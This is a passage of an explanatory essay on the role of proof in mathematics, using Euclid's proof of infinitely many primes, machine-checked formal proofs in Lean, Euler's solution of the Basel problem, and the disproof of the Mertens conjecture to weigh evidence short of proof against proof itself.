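# Is proof needed in mathematics? The case for and against proof as a route to truth

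## What a mathematical proof is, and what the dispute is about

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted premises by steps that other mathematicians can check. Mathematicians call a proved statement a theorem and build on it. They count a statement without a proof as open, even if it has held in every case anyone has tried. *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, the philosopher Alan Baker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the received view of how mathematics works. Descartes already held in the 1620s that a mathematician must deduce each proposition from known principles, with a clear view of every step.

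Mathematicians often believe a statement well before they can prove it. Paul Halmos wrote in 1968 that a mathematician at work guesses, jumps to conclusions and becomes convinced "long before he can write down a logical proof" (quoted in *Proof, reasoning and imagination*). Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what a proof adds once the mathematician is convinced. The disagreement has recently become a practical one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a proof of the hypothesis that is 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could have read in the day the checking took.

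### A proof that the primes never run out

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Primes become less common as the numbers grow, but Euclid proved around 300 BC that there are infinitely many.

Multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number q. Dividing q by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides q. But some prime must divide q. If q is prime, it divides itself. If it is not, it splits into smaller factors, which may split again, and because the factors keep shrinking, the process must end in primes. So some prime is not on the list. This is true of every finite list, so no finite list contains all the primes.

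For the list 2, 3, 5, q is 31, a new prime. For the six primes up to 13, q is 30,031, which is 59 times 509, and neither factor is on the list.

A computer can print the first billion primes, but the printout can't establish that there are infinitely many, because it is equally consistent with the billionth prime being the last. A longer printout has the same defect. Euclid's argument covers every finite list of primes, because it assumes only that the list is finite.

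Euclid's argument does have premises, such as the ordinary rules of multiplication and division. A sceptic can ask for proofs of those, and the chain of proofs ends in axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees*, an essay reprinted from a mathematics magazine, emphasises this point. People accept the axioms of arithmetic either because they seem self-evident or because they have the right consequences, and neither reason is a proof. A change in definitions can also overturn a theorem. Two centuries ago mathematicians had a sound proof that all functions are continuous, but the theorem became false when they adopted a broader definition of a function. These are real limits on the certainty that proof can give, but they give little reason to trust the computer's list of primes instead, because anyone who doubts the arithmetic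 in Euclid's argument has to doubt that list as well.

### Published proofs and formal proofs

Euclid's argument above is in ordinary language and skips steps that a reader can fill in. Proofs in mathematical journals are similar, but much longer and with larger steps. A formal proof, by contrast, is written in a fixed logical language so that every step can be checked mechanically. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) gives the standard definition: a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of a fixed set of rules. Finding such a sequence may take a great deal of insight, though checking it takes none. Logicians have shown that for sufficiently strong theories no mechanical method can decide whether a given statement has a formal proof.

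Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of proof relate. On the Standard View, a published proof is good because it could, with enough work, become a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, think this is backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so it is no surprise that good arguments fit. Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, makes a milder objection: every proof may have a formal counterpart, but a mathematician can know the proof without knowing anything about the counterpart. The Standard View gets some support from the formalization of the odd order theorem, a long-accepted result in algebra, because researchers found gaps in the accepted argument and had to fill them.

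Hardly anyone writes formal proofs by hand. People, and now AI systems, write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Coq that checks the proofs. The author enters a statement and a proof of it. The program checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by the permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A new proof in Lean can cite any theorem in its shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

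Formal proofs used to take enormous labour. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an AI system at the company Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The system formalized an existing argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, identifies its source as a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof. Pelc had argued that formal proofs could not add to anyone's confidence in many theorems, because nobody knew whether they could be short enough to write out. That reason no longer applies to theorems like Fermat's, now that such a proof has been written out.

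The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code appear to express this, and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, since no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because the statement could have a valid proof and readers could take it for the hard theorem.

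Nor is it always a matter of reading two lines. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code that autumn, about 38 came with code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

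According to Pelc, anyone who believes a machine-checked theorem still has to trust the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the hardware, and the honesty of whoever reports the result. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Running the same proof through several independently written checkers makes such an error much less likely.

### Evidence short of proof

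A reader of Euclid's proof might guess that the number it produces is always prime when the list of primes starts at 2 and skips none. A precise mathematical statement like this is called a conjecture until somebody proves or refutes it. The first five cases give numerical evidence for it, since 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311 are all prime. But the sixth number is 30,031, which is 59 times 509, as shown above. It is a counterexample, a single case that makes a general statement false.

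A heuristic argument supports a statement by reasoning from a plausible assumption that nobody has proved. The Scientific American essay gives one for the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Primes seem to fall at random and there are infinitely many of them, so pairs should keep appearing at every distance, including 2. The essay describes this argument as quite convincing. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, and the only such pair is 2 and 3 (one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime). Number theorists avoid this problem by building facts about divisibility into the argument and assuming that the primes otherwise behave as if random.

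All of this is evidence short of proof, and mathematicians readily say how strong they think it is. Aberdein collects the adjectives they use in print, from "meagre" to "massive" and "overwhelming". In one of his examples, Vašek Chvátal published a conjecture in 2004 with what he called meagre evidence. Xiaomin Chen proved it before the paper appeared, and Chvátal added a note saying so. Aberdein points out that if proof were the only evidence in mathematics, either Chvátal had no evidence to report or Chen's proof added nothing to it.

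Philosophers measure how strongly someone believes a claim by credence, a probability between 0 and 1 that can change with the evidence. For example, your credence that a fair coin will land heads should be 0.5. A specialist's credence in a well-tested conjecture may be very close to 1, and part of the dispute is whether that can ever be enough without a proof.

### What proofs are for

A proof establishes that a statement is true, and an explanatory proof also shows why it is true. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One can prove this by checking the formula for n = 1, then showing that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. This proof is valid, but many readers feel that it doesn't show where the formula comes from. The blog post *explanations of mathematical explanation* favors an explanatory proof that uses a picture. Two copies of a triangle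 of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 dots fit together to make a 4 by 5 rectangle, so each triangle has half of 20 dots. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, reports that mathematicians themselves distinguish explanatory proofs from others, though it is hard to say what makes a proof explanatory. Greater generality can't be the whole answer, since the picture is, if anything, less general than the first proof.

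Mathematicians also catch errors by writing proofs out. *Proof, reasoning and imagination* describes ideas that seemed to fit together beautifully but failed once its author worked through the details. Written proofs can also contain errors. Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a flaw, and he and Richard Taylor published the repair in 1995.

Proofs also provide methods. The philosopher Yehuda Rav compared them to a scientist's experimental procedures, which others study for techniques they can use elsewhere. He imagined an oracle that would rule on the truth of any mathematical statement, and thought it would end mathematics, because new concepts come out of the search for proofs. It isn't obvious that it would, since people with an oracle could still want to know why its answers were correct, and would go on looking for proofs.

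Finally, a proof lets strangers rely on a result. Halmos's private conviction does not help a colleague who does not share his intuitions. Weatherall and Wolfson cite an account by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in which a proof should convince a relevant expert who considers each of its steps, without the expert having to trust its author.

### Four positions, three questions

The orthodox position is that only proof gives mathematical knowledge. On this view, other evidence can guide research and raise confidence in a statement, but nobody knows the statement is true until someone proves it. Paseau (2023) rejects this position in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, but concedes that it is almost universal and names Marc Lange as a recent defender.

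Paseau and the Scientific American essay treat proof as one strong kind of evidence among others. They argue that a proof differs only in degree from a very good case without one, because axioms rest on something other than proof and proofs can contain mistakes. Paseau goes further and holds that the best evidence short of proof can amount to knowledge.

Weatherall and Wolfson, like the geometer William Thurston, whom they quote, think proof matters chiefly because it helps people understand mathematics. In their view, a correct proof that no human can follow does not contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do.

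People can also value a proof as an achievement, however little it adds to their confidence in the theorem. Mathematicians have found at least 200 proofs of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and the later ones cannot have been needed to convince anyone. Some of them bring new understanding, but mathematicians also look for new proofs because they value beauty. Lange's *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* treats a proof's beauty and its power to explain as separate qualities.

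These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they often answer different questions. One is whether a person needs a proof to be justified in believing a statement, that is, to have good enough reasons for believing it. Another is whether she needs a proof to know it. A belief must also be true to count as knowledge, and most philosophers think that even a justified true belief can fall short. Someone holding one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has excellent reason to believe she will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. So very high confidence in an arithmetical statement may not be enough for knowledge either.

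Understanding a theorem may require a proof, and even having one may not be enough. Karaali (2019), in *On Mathematical Ways of Knowing*, imagines a mathematician who has read about the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, and trusts it without having followed it. Karaali is willing to say that this mathematician knows the theorem, but it is much less clear whether she understands it.

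A person can therefore consistently believe that numerical evidence justifies belief in a conjecture, that nobody knows the conjecture is true until someone proves it, and that a proof of several million lines would provide that knowledge without improving anyone's understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification is not their main concern, so much of what they argue could be true even if Paseau is right.

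The dispute is about statements that no one has proved. Nobody in it objects to relying on someone else's proof. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, Paseau included, know it because reliable sources told them that Wiles had proved it.

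## Euler's sum of inverse squares: a truth accepted before it was proved

In 1735 Leonhard Euler found the exact value of a famous infinite sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, where the denominators are the squares of the whole numbers. The value is the number that the running total approaches as more terms are added. Euler's argument had a gap, but he had good reasons to trust the answer, and it was right.

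*Dances between continuous and discrete* (Pengelley, 2007) traces the question to Pietro Mengoli in 1650. Leibniz and the brothers Jakob and Johann Bernoulli all failed to answer it, and it became known as the Basel problem after the Bernoullis' home town. Leibniz had found that 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ... equals π/4, so mathematicians had some reason to look for an answer involving π. Jakob Bernoulli asked anyone who solved the problem to write to him, but no one had done so when he died in 1705.

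### Computing the sum

Adding the terms one by one takes far too long to give an accurate value for the sum. Each term 1/n² is slightly smaller than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n and slightly larger than 1/n − 1/(n + 1). If you add up these differences for all the terms after the Nth, almost everything cancels, which shows that the missing terms total between 1/(N + 1) and 1/N. So the error after N terms is about 1/N. A thousand terms give 1.6439, which is wrong in the third decimal place. Six correct places take about a million terms, and twenty take more than 10²⁰.

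Euler got six places by rewriting the sum. In *The summation of an innumerable progression*, which he wrote in 1731, he approximated it as 1.644934. The exercise sheet *The Basel Problem and the Riemann Hypothesis* gives the identity he used:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = (ln 2)² + (1 + 1/8 + 1/36 + 1/128 + ...)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the nth term in the last bracket is 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹n²). The powers of 2 make these terms shrink so quickly that about fifteen are enough. The two parts come to 0.480453 and 1.164481.

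Euler then discovered a much stronger method, a formula that replaces a sum with an integral and a series of corrections. He had used it to calculate the sum to twenty decimal places by October 1735, and he presented the exact answer seven and a half weeks later.

### The derivation

Euler started from the relation between a polynomial's zeros (the values of x that make it 0) and its coefficients. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and its only zeros are 2 and 3, each occurring once, then these zeros determine its coefficients, because it must be (1 − x/2)(1 − x/3), which multiplies out to 1 − (5/6)x + x²/6. The coefficient of x is minus the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, the reciprocals of the zeros.

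The sine function has a series that mathematicians already knew, with x in radians:

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − ...

Dividing by x gives 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − ..., which looks like a polynomial that never ends. It equals 1 at x = 0. Its zeros are those of the sine apart from 0 itself, namely π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial and wrote it as a product with one factor for each zero. The factors for π and −π combine into 1 − x²/π², and the other pairs combine in the same way:

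sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) ...

Each x² term in this product comes from multiplying the x² part of one bracket by the 1s from all the others. The coefficient of x² is therefore −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...). In the series for sin(x)/x, the coefficient of x² is −1/6. If the two expressions are the same function, these coefficients are equal, and the sum is π²/6.

The coefficients of x⁴ in the same product show that the inverse fourth powers add up to π⁴/90. Euler continued up to the twelfth powers in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*.

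### The gap

Polya (1954), in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, says that in strict logic Euler's step was "an outright fallacy", because he applied a rule about polynomials to something that is not a polynomial. Sandifer (2004), in *Basel Problem with Integrals*, gives a function for which the same step fails, eˣ sin(x)/x. Since eˣ is never 0 and equals 1 at x = 0, multiplying by it changes neither the zeros nor the value at 0, so Euler's reasoning would give the new function the same product. But the series for the new function begins 1 + x + x²/3. Comparing the coefficients of x² gives −π²/3 for the sum, which is impossible because every term is positive.

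Writing a function as a product of factors, one for each zero, works for polynomials because two polynomials with the same zeros can differ only by a constant factor. Two infinite series with the same zeros can also differ by a factor like eˣ, which varies but is never 0, and Euler's argument did not rule out such a factor for the sine. The method also requires knowing every zero, including any complex ones, and Euler does not seem to have known in 1735 that the sine has only real zeros. Sandifer thinks nobody raised the eˣ objection at the time, though Euler apparently sensed that his explanation of this step was incomplete.

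### Euler's checks

Euler already knew the sum to many decimal places. When he multiplied it by six and took the square root, he got 3.141592653589793238, which is π to 18 places.

Pengelley suspects that the decimals had probably convinced Euler of the answer before he had a derivation, although Euler wrote that he found the formula "quite unexpectedly". If Pengelley is right, the match is weaker evidence for the method, since Euler could have kept trying methods until one produced the number he wanted. The match is still very strong evidence for the value, because nobody could have tried anything like 10¹⁸ simple expressions in π, and so an accidental match to 18 places is hard to believe.

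He also tested the method on a case where he knew the answer. The function 1 − sin x is 0 wherever the sine equals 1, at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2 and so on. Each of these zeros counts twice, because the sine curve touches its maximum there without crossing it. The series for 1 − sin x begins 1 − x, and comparing the coefficients of x gives

1 = (4/π)(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...)

This is Leibniz's series. A similar calculation, with 1/√2 in place of 1, produced a series Newton had published. Euler wrote that anyone who found the method unreliable would see here "a great confirmation", and that nothing else derived from the method should be doubted. That goes too far, because the method fails for eˣ sin(x)/x. The checks supported the particular products Euler had tested, but gave only limited support to the general rule.

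Setting x = π/2 in Euler's product for sin(x)/x gives a product for π that John Wallis had published in 1655. This agreement was a further, direct check on Euler's product, since an unnoticed factor of eˣ would have made the result wrong by a factor of almost 5.

Experimental scientists trust a result more when another laboratory reproduces it with different equipment. Agreement between independent calculations supports a mathematical result in the same way. Repeating Euler's derivation would catch slips in the algebra but would not close the gap in its reasoning. He calculated his decimals from integrals and corrections, without using the zeros of the sine, so mistakes in the two calculations are unlikely to have produced the same 18 digits. The further sums are not fully independent of each other, since they all come from one product. They count as separate evidence only insofar as Euler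 compared each with its own numerical value, as Polya reports he did for several of them.

Agreement of this kind can also reveal connections that nobody suspected. The number theorist Barry Mazur's Simons Foundation essay *Shadows of Evidence* describes how John McKay noticed in the 1970s that 196,884, a number from complex analysis, is one more than 196,883, a number from the theory of finite groups. McKay correctly took this as a sign that the two subjects were closely related.

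### A guess that failed

Less than two years before he solved the Basel problem, Euler made a similar guess that was wrong. In a letter to Daniel Bernoulli of February 1734, he described a series that he had thought gave the base-10 logarithm of any number. Gautschi's *On Euler's attempt to compute logarithms by interpolation* reproduces the passage. The series gives the correct logarithm at 1, 10, 100 and every higher power of ten, and it converges quickly. But when Euler used it to find the logarithm of 9, the answer was much too small. The series gives 0.8977, and the true value is 0.9542.

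The formula agreed exactly with the logarithm at infinitely many points but was still false. Those agreements gave no evidence for it, because Euler had built the series to pass through those points. The value at 9 was a real test because the construction didn't guarantee it. Euler had again extended a procedure for polynomials to the infinite case, and this time a single calculation showed that the extension failed.

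### What the later proof added

In 1741 Euler wrote a proof that avoids infinite products altogether. Sandifer describes it as a seldom-read paper in an obscure literary journal. Let s be the angle whose sine is x. As x goes from 0 to 1, s goes from 0 to π/2, so the integral of s ds is half the square of π/2, or π²/8. Euler then computed the same integral another way. He wrote s as a series in powers of x,

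s = x + (1/2)(x³/3) + (1·3/2·4)(x⁵/5) + ...

and replaced ds with dx/√(1 − x²). When he integrated term by term, the awkward fractions cancelled and left

π²/8 = 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + 1/49 + ...

This is the sum over the odd numbers only. Every whole number is an odd number times a power of 2, so multiplying by 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., which is 4/3, adds the even terms and gives π²/6. Sandifer says a modern reader needs to fill in only a few routine steps to make the proof rigorous.

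The proof established that the sum equals π²/6 exactly, which no number of matching decimals can do. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. By 1741, though, it would have been odd to expect the sum to differ from π²/6 in the thirtieth decimal place, so the proof probably made a well-informed reader only slightly more confident.

The proof yields only the sum of the inverse squares, while the sine product in the faulty argument also yields the sums of the inverse fourth powers, sixth powers and all other even powers. The product also shows where the π comes from, so a reader who wants to understand that may well prefer the 1735 version. But Karl Weierstrass supplied the theory of when such products are legitimate only in 1876. He showed that in general the product needs an extra factor that is never 0, and that for the sine this factor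 is 1.

### Plausible reasoning and quasi-empirical methods

Polya uses Euler's sum to show how mathematicians reason before they have a proof. He calls this plausible reasoning and contrasts it with the demonstrative reasoning of proofs. He concludes from the case that a conjecture becomes more credible when someone verifies a new consequence of it, and also when a similar conjecture becomes more credible. The Leibniz check gave the second kind of support, because it tested the product for 1 − sin x rather than the one for sin(x)/x.

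Probability theory makes the principle about consequences precise. If a conjecture A implies a result B, learning B raises the credence in A from P(A) to P(A)/P(B). The less likely B seemed beforehand, the greater the increase. An 18-digit match is very unlikely unless the formula is right. The logarithm series was certain to be correct at the powers of ten, so P(B) was 1 and the matches there should not have raised anyone's credence.

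Euler sometimes gave weight to consequences that he had not verified. *Is it plausible* (2023), also by Mazur, discusses Euler's conjecture that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime. Euler liked it partly because it implied that every number is a sum of three triangular numbers, which he believed but could not prove. Mazur finds this reasoning strange, and it does seem weak, because an unproved consequence can hardly give a conjecture more support than the consequence itself has.

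Polya did not conclude that mathematics could do without proof. He wrote that mathematicians "secure" their knowledge by demonstrative reasoning, and he noted that Euler kept doubting and checking his result until he had a better proof. Felix Klein, a leading German mathematician of the late 19th century, held that the work of first announcing a theorem is at least as valuable as the work of proving it. Klein's claim is about credit, so someone who thinks only proof gives knowledge can accept it.

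In *What is Mathematical Truth?* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used Euler's sum to illustrate how fruitful quasi-empirical methods can be. These methods test hypotheses as physics does, but with calculations instead of observations. Putnam thought that mathematicians rely on them even in accepting axioms, since modern set theory owes its secure position largely to its success in applications. Bueno (2013), in *Putnam and the Indispensability of Mathematics*, treats this as one of three views that Putnam held at different times, and argues that each runs into difficulties. Euler's sum supports Putnam's claim that such methods discover truths, but it gives less support to the idea that they could replace proof, because Putnam can call the discovery a success without any doubt only because it has since been proved.

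### Do we remember only the guesses that worked?

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, suggested in *The use of many independent lines of evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a confidence of more than 99.9999% in Euler's result might have been appropriate before it was proved. He reasoned that any single argument may contain a mistake and so cannot justify extreme confidence, but that several independent arguments can. He had never heard of a mathematical statement with support as robust as Euler's that turned out to be false.

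A commenter questioned the figure, which Sinick had at first linked to the roughly 25,000 mathematics papers that appeared online in 2012. Even if all those papers had relied on an argument like Euler's and none had failed, a reliability of about 99.997% per argument would make that result unsurprising. Hardly any of them did rely on such an argument, so the real record covers far fewer cases. Sinick agreed that his argument wasn't tight and called the figure a best guess.

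He was also relying on the cases he had heard of, and people retell the story of a brilliant guess far more often when it was right. Euler's incorrect logarithm series, for example, is rarely mentioned. But Euler found that error with his own check, which suggests that the selection effect is weaker for guesses that have passed severe checks than for guesses in general.

Other commenters looked for a well-supported statement that had failed. Some offered the Mertens conjecture, which had held in every case anyone computed, but the reply was that it lacked theoretical support comparable to Euler's. A better candidate was a theorem that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1821, with what he took to be a proof. It says that if a sequence of continuous functions approaches a limit at every point, the limit is continuous too. The functions x, x², x³ and so on refute it. Each is continuous between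 0 and 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

Sinick's critic thought Cauchy's theorem had been at least as well supported as Euler's sum, since it had worked for the functions people had considered and many existing arguments relied on it. Sinick answered that Cauchy would have found the counterexample if he had tested his claim as hard as Euler did. The critic replied that counterexamples look obvious only afterwards. Sinick seems to be right that Euler did more testing, but testing could also reveal more about Euler's claim than about Cauchy's. Euler's claim was about one number, so checking a few decimal places would almost certainly have exposed a wrong formula. Cauchy's theorem covered every convergent sequence of continuous functions, so it could be false even if it held in every case anyone had tried.

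## The Mertens conjecture: a pattern that held in every case checked and is false

In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a certain running total, M(x), is always smaller in size than the square root of x. Computers have since confirmed this for every x from 2 to 10¹⁶. But Odlyzko and te Riele proved in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985) that it fails for infinitely many x, although nobody has found one.

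### The running total

The Möbius function, written μ(n), depends on the prime factors of n. If a square larger than 1 divides n, then μ(n) is 0. Otherwise μ(n) is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1 because 6 = 2 × 3, μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12. The number 1 has zero prime factors, and zero is even, so μ(1) = 1. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all whole numbers n from 1 up to x.

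| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| √n | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

The conjecture is that M(x) lies between −√x and √x for every x above 1. Mathematicians cared about it mainly because it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

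Thomas Stieltjes had the idea before Mertens. In an 1885 letter, which te Riele (1985) quotes in *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture*, he claimed to have a proof that M(x)/√x always stays between two fixed bounds, and added that the bounds were probably 1 and −1. He never published the proof. His papers contained a table of M(x) up to 1,200 and for two short stretches beyond, and his editors suspected that his claim rested on this table. Mertens calculated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and concluded that his inequality was "very probable".

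Robert von Sterneck extended the tables to selected values of x as high as 5 million and proposed that M(x) stays within half the square root of x once x passes 200. He called this an "extremely probable number-theoretic law". It first fails at x = 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and half the square root of x is 43,946.1.

The full bound held for much longer. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed every value of M(x) up to x = 10¹⁶, which took seven and a half months. Beyond x = 200, the largest absolute value of M(x)/√x in that range is 0.571, at about x = 7.77 billion, less than a millionth of the way to 10¹⁶. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, repeated the calculation in about a week and added two isolated values, M(10²⁴) and M(10²⁵). Both are less than a tenth of √x in absolute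 value.

### A disproof without a counterexample

Odlyzko and te Riele proved that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 infinitely often and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. They did it by treating the ratio as a sum of waves. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the primes, and each of its zeros (apart from some trivial ones) contributes a wave. Writing y for ln x, the ratio is approximately

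2α₁ cos(γ₁y − ψ₁) + 2α₂ cos(γ₂y − ψ₂) + ...

Here γ is the height of a zero in the complex plane, and it sets the frequency of the wave. The numbers α and ψ also come from the zero, and they set the wave's size and starting point.

The waves are small, but their sizes add up to infinity. If enough of them peaked at nearly the same y, the ratio would exceed 1. This takes at least 54 waves, even if they line up perfectly. Odlyzko and te Riele aimed for 70, whose peaks add up to 1.0787. They estimated that the smallest y to bring all 70 close to their peaks would be around 10⁷⁰, so trying values one after another was hopeless. But in 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Odlyzko and te Riele translated their problem into one about lattices. They computed the first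 2,000 zeros to more than 100 digits and then needed about ten hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer to find values of y that worked.

The infinitely many other waves might have cancelled the 70. A theorem that Albert Ingham proved in 1942 deals with them by replacing the infinite sum with a finite one in which the higher zeros get less and less weight. The finite sum is an average of the ratio over nearby values of y, so the ratio must somewhere be at least as large as that sum. A finite sum of waves also keeps returning close to any value it has taken, so the excess recurs forever. The theorem requires the Riemann hypothesis only for the zeros in the finite sum, and computers had already checked those.

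This argument doesn't produce an x for which the conjecture fails, but later work has put an upper limit on the first one. The original 1985 data give a limit of e raised to the power 3.21 × 10⁶⁴. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered the exponent to 1.96 × 10¹⁹, which still leaves a limit with more than eight billion billion digits. Hurst has also proved that the ratio reaches more extreme values, 1.826 and −1.837.

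None of this refutes what Stieltjes said he had proved, that some fixed bound exists. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), most experts think that claim is false too.

### Why the checking gave no warning

The waves depend on ln x, which grows only from 0 to about 37 as x goes from 1 to 10¹⁶. The slowest wave completes a cycle every 0.44 units, so all the values Hurst computed in that range cover only about 83 of its cycles. Extending the search to 10¹⁷ would add about five more. Dozens of waves have to peak together to break the bound, and 83 cycles give them few chances to do so. Odlyzko and te Riele estimated that the ratio is typically about 0.17 in size and very rarely passes 0.5.

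Nobody knows exactly how fast the peaks of M(x)/√x grow. Kim and Nguyen report that, under every conjecture still standing, they grow like some power of ln ln ln x. This triple logarithm is 1.28 at 10¹⁶, 1.40 at 10²⁵, and only 3.8 even at Kim and Nguyen's limit for the first failure. If any of these conjectures is right, the growth is far too slow to show up in a table.

Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune extrapolated anyway. Their computations suggested in 2004 that the peaks grow like half the square root of ln ln ln x, which would put the first failure near e raised to the power 5.15 × 10²³. Kim and Nguyen proved that the first failure occurs below a limit whose exponent is about 26,000 times smaller. So people have extrapolated wrongly from the values of M(x) at least twice, once to conclude that the bound never fails and once to estimate where it first fails.

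### Two other patterns that failed

The logarithmic integral li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, is a very good estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and li gives 50,849,235, which is 1,701 too many. The estimate is too high for every x checked, up to at least 10¹⁹. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the prime count overtakes li(x) infinitely often, though his proof did not show where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it first happens before e^(e^(e^79)), or roughly 10^(10^(10^34)), now known as Skewes's number. Later calculations found a crossing near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is probably the first.

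The other pattern concerns whole numbers with an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether such numbers make up at least half of the numbers from 1 to x for every x of 2 or more. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that they do not, again without giving an example. The smallest x for which they make up less than half is 906,150,257.

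Both patterns have a real cause. The logarithmic integral effectively counts each square of a prime as half a prime, so it tends to overshoot. Numbers with an odd number of prime factors have a similar small advantage. In each case the zeros of the zeta function add waves to this steady bias, and the waves eventually outweigh it. Someone who had checked only the first million values could not have told that the pattern in prime factors would fail within a billion and that the overshoot would probably last to 10³¹⁶.

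### What a random walk predicts

Suppose each value of μ(n) were chosen independently at random. About 39% of whole numbers are divisible by a square larger than 1, so let μ(n) be 0 with that probability and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. M(x) is then a random walk, and its typical distance from 0 after x steps is 0.78√x. By the law of the iterated logarithm, such a walk passes √(x ln ln x) infinitely often. Since ln ln x has no upper limit, the walk eventually exceeds any constant multiple of √x, so anyone who trusted this model would have rejected both Mertens's conjecture and Stieltjes's claim, whatever the tables showed.

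The random walk model correctly predicts that the conjecture is false, but it describes M(x) poorly. At any large x, such a walk has about a one in five chance of being outside the square root bound, so it would almost certainly have broken the bound long before 10¹⁶. It would also have returned to 0 about 100 million times on average up to 10¹⁶, while Hurst counted 367 million returns. A careful reader of the tables could fairly have concluded that the data refuted the model. Odlyzko and te Riele were sceptical of precise predictions from it, because the zeros of the zeta function determine how M(x) behaves.

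Ingham gave a better reason for doubt in 1942. He showed that if M(x)/√x stays within fixed bounds, then the heights of the zeros must satisfy infinitely many equations in which whole-number multiples of some of the heights add up to 0. Nobody knew of a reason why any such equation should hold. Paul Bateman and colleagues later looked for simple ones among the first few zeros and found none. Well before 1985, most experts therefore thought the conjecture was probably false, although every computed value agreed with it.

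If the heights are unrelated, the waves drift in and out of step, and every possible alignment eventually occurs. The ratio then has no upper limit but reaches large values extremely slowly, which fits both the tables and the disproof. In *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function*, Nathan Ng expects violations of the bound to be very rare even in the long run. Here a heuristic argument was a better guide than the data, though this was much more true of Ingham's argument about the zeros than of the random walk.

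### The presumption of independence

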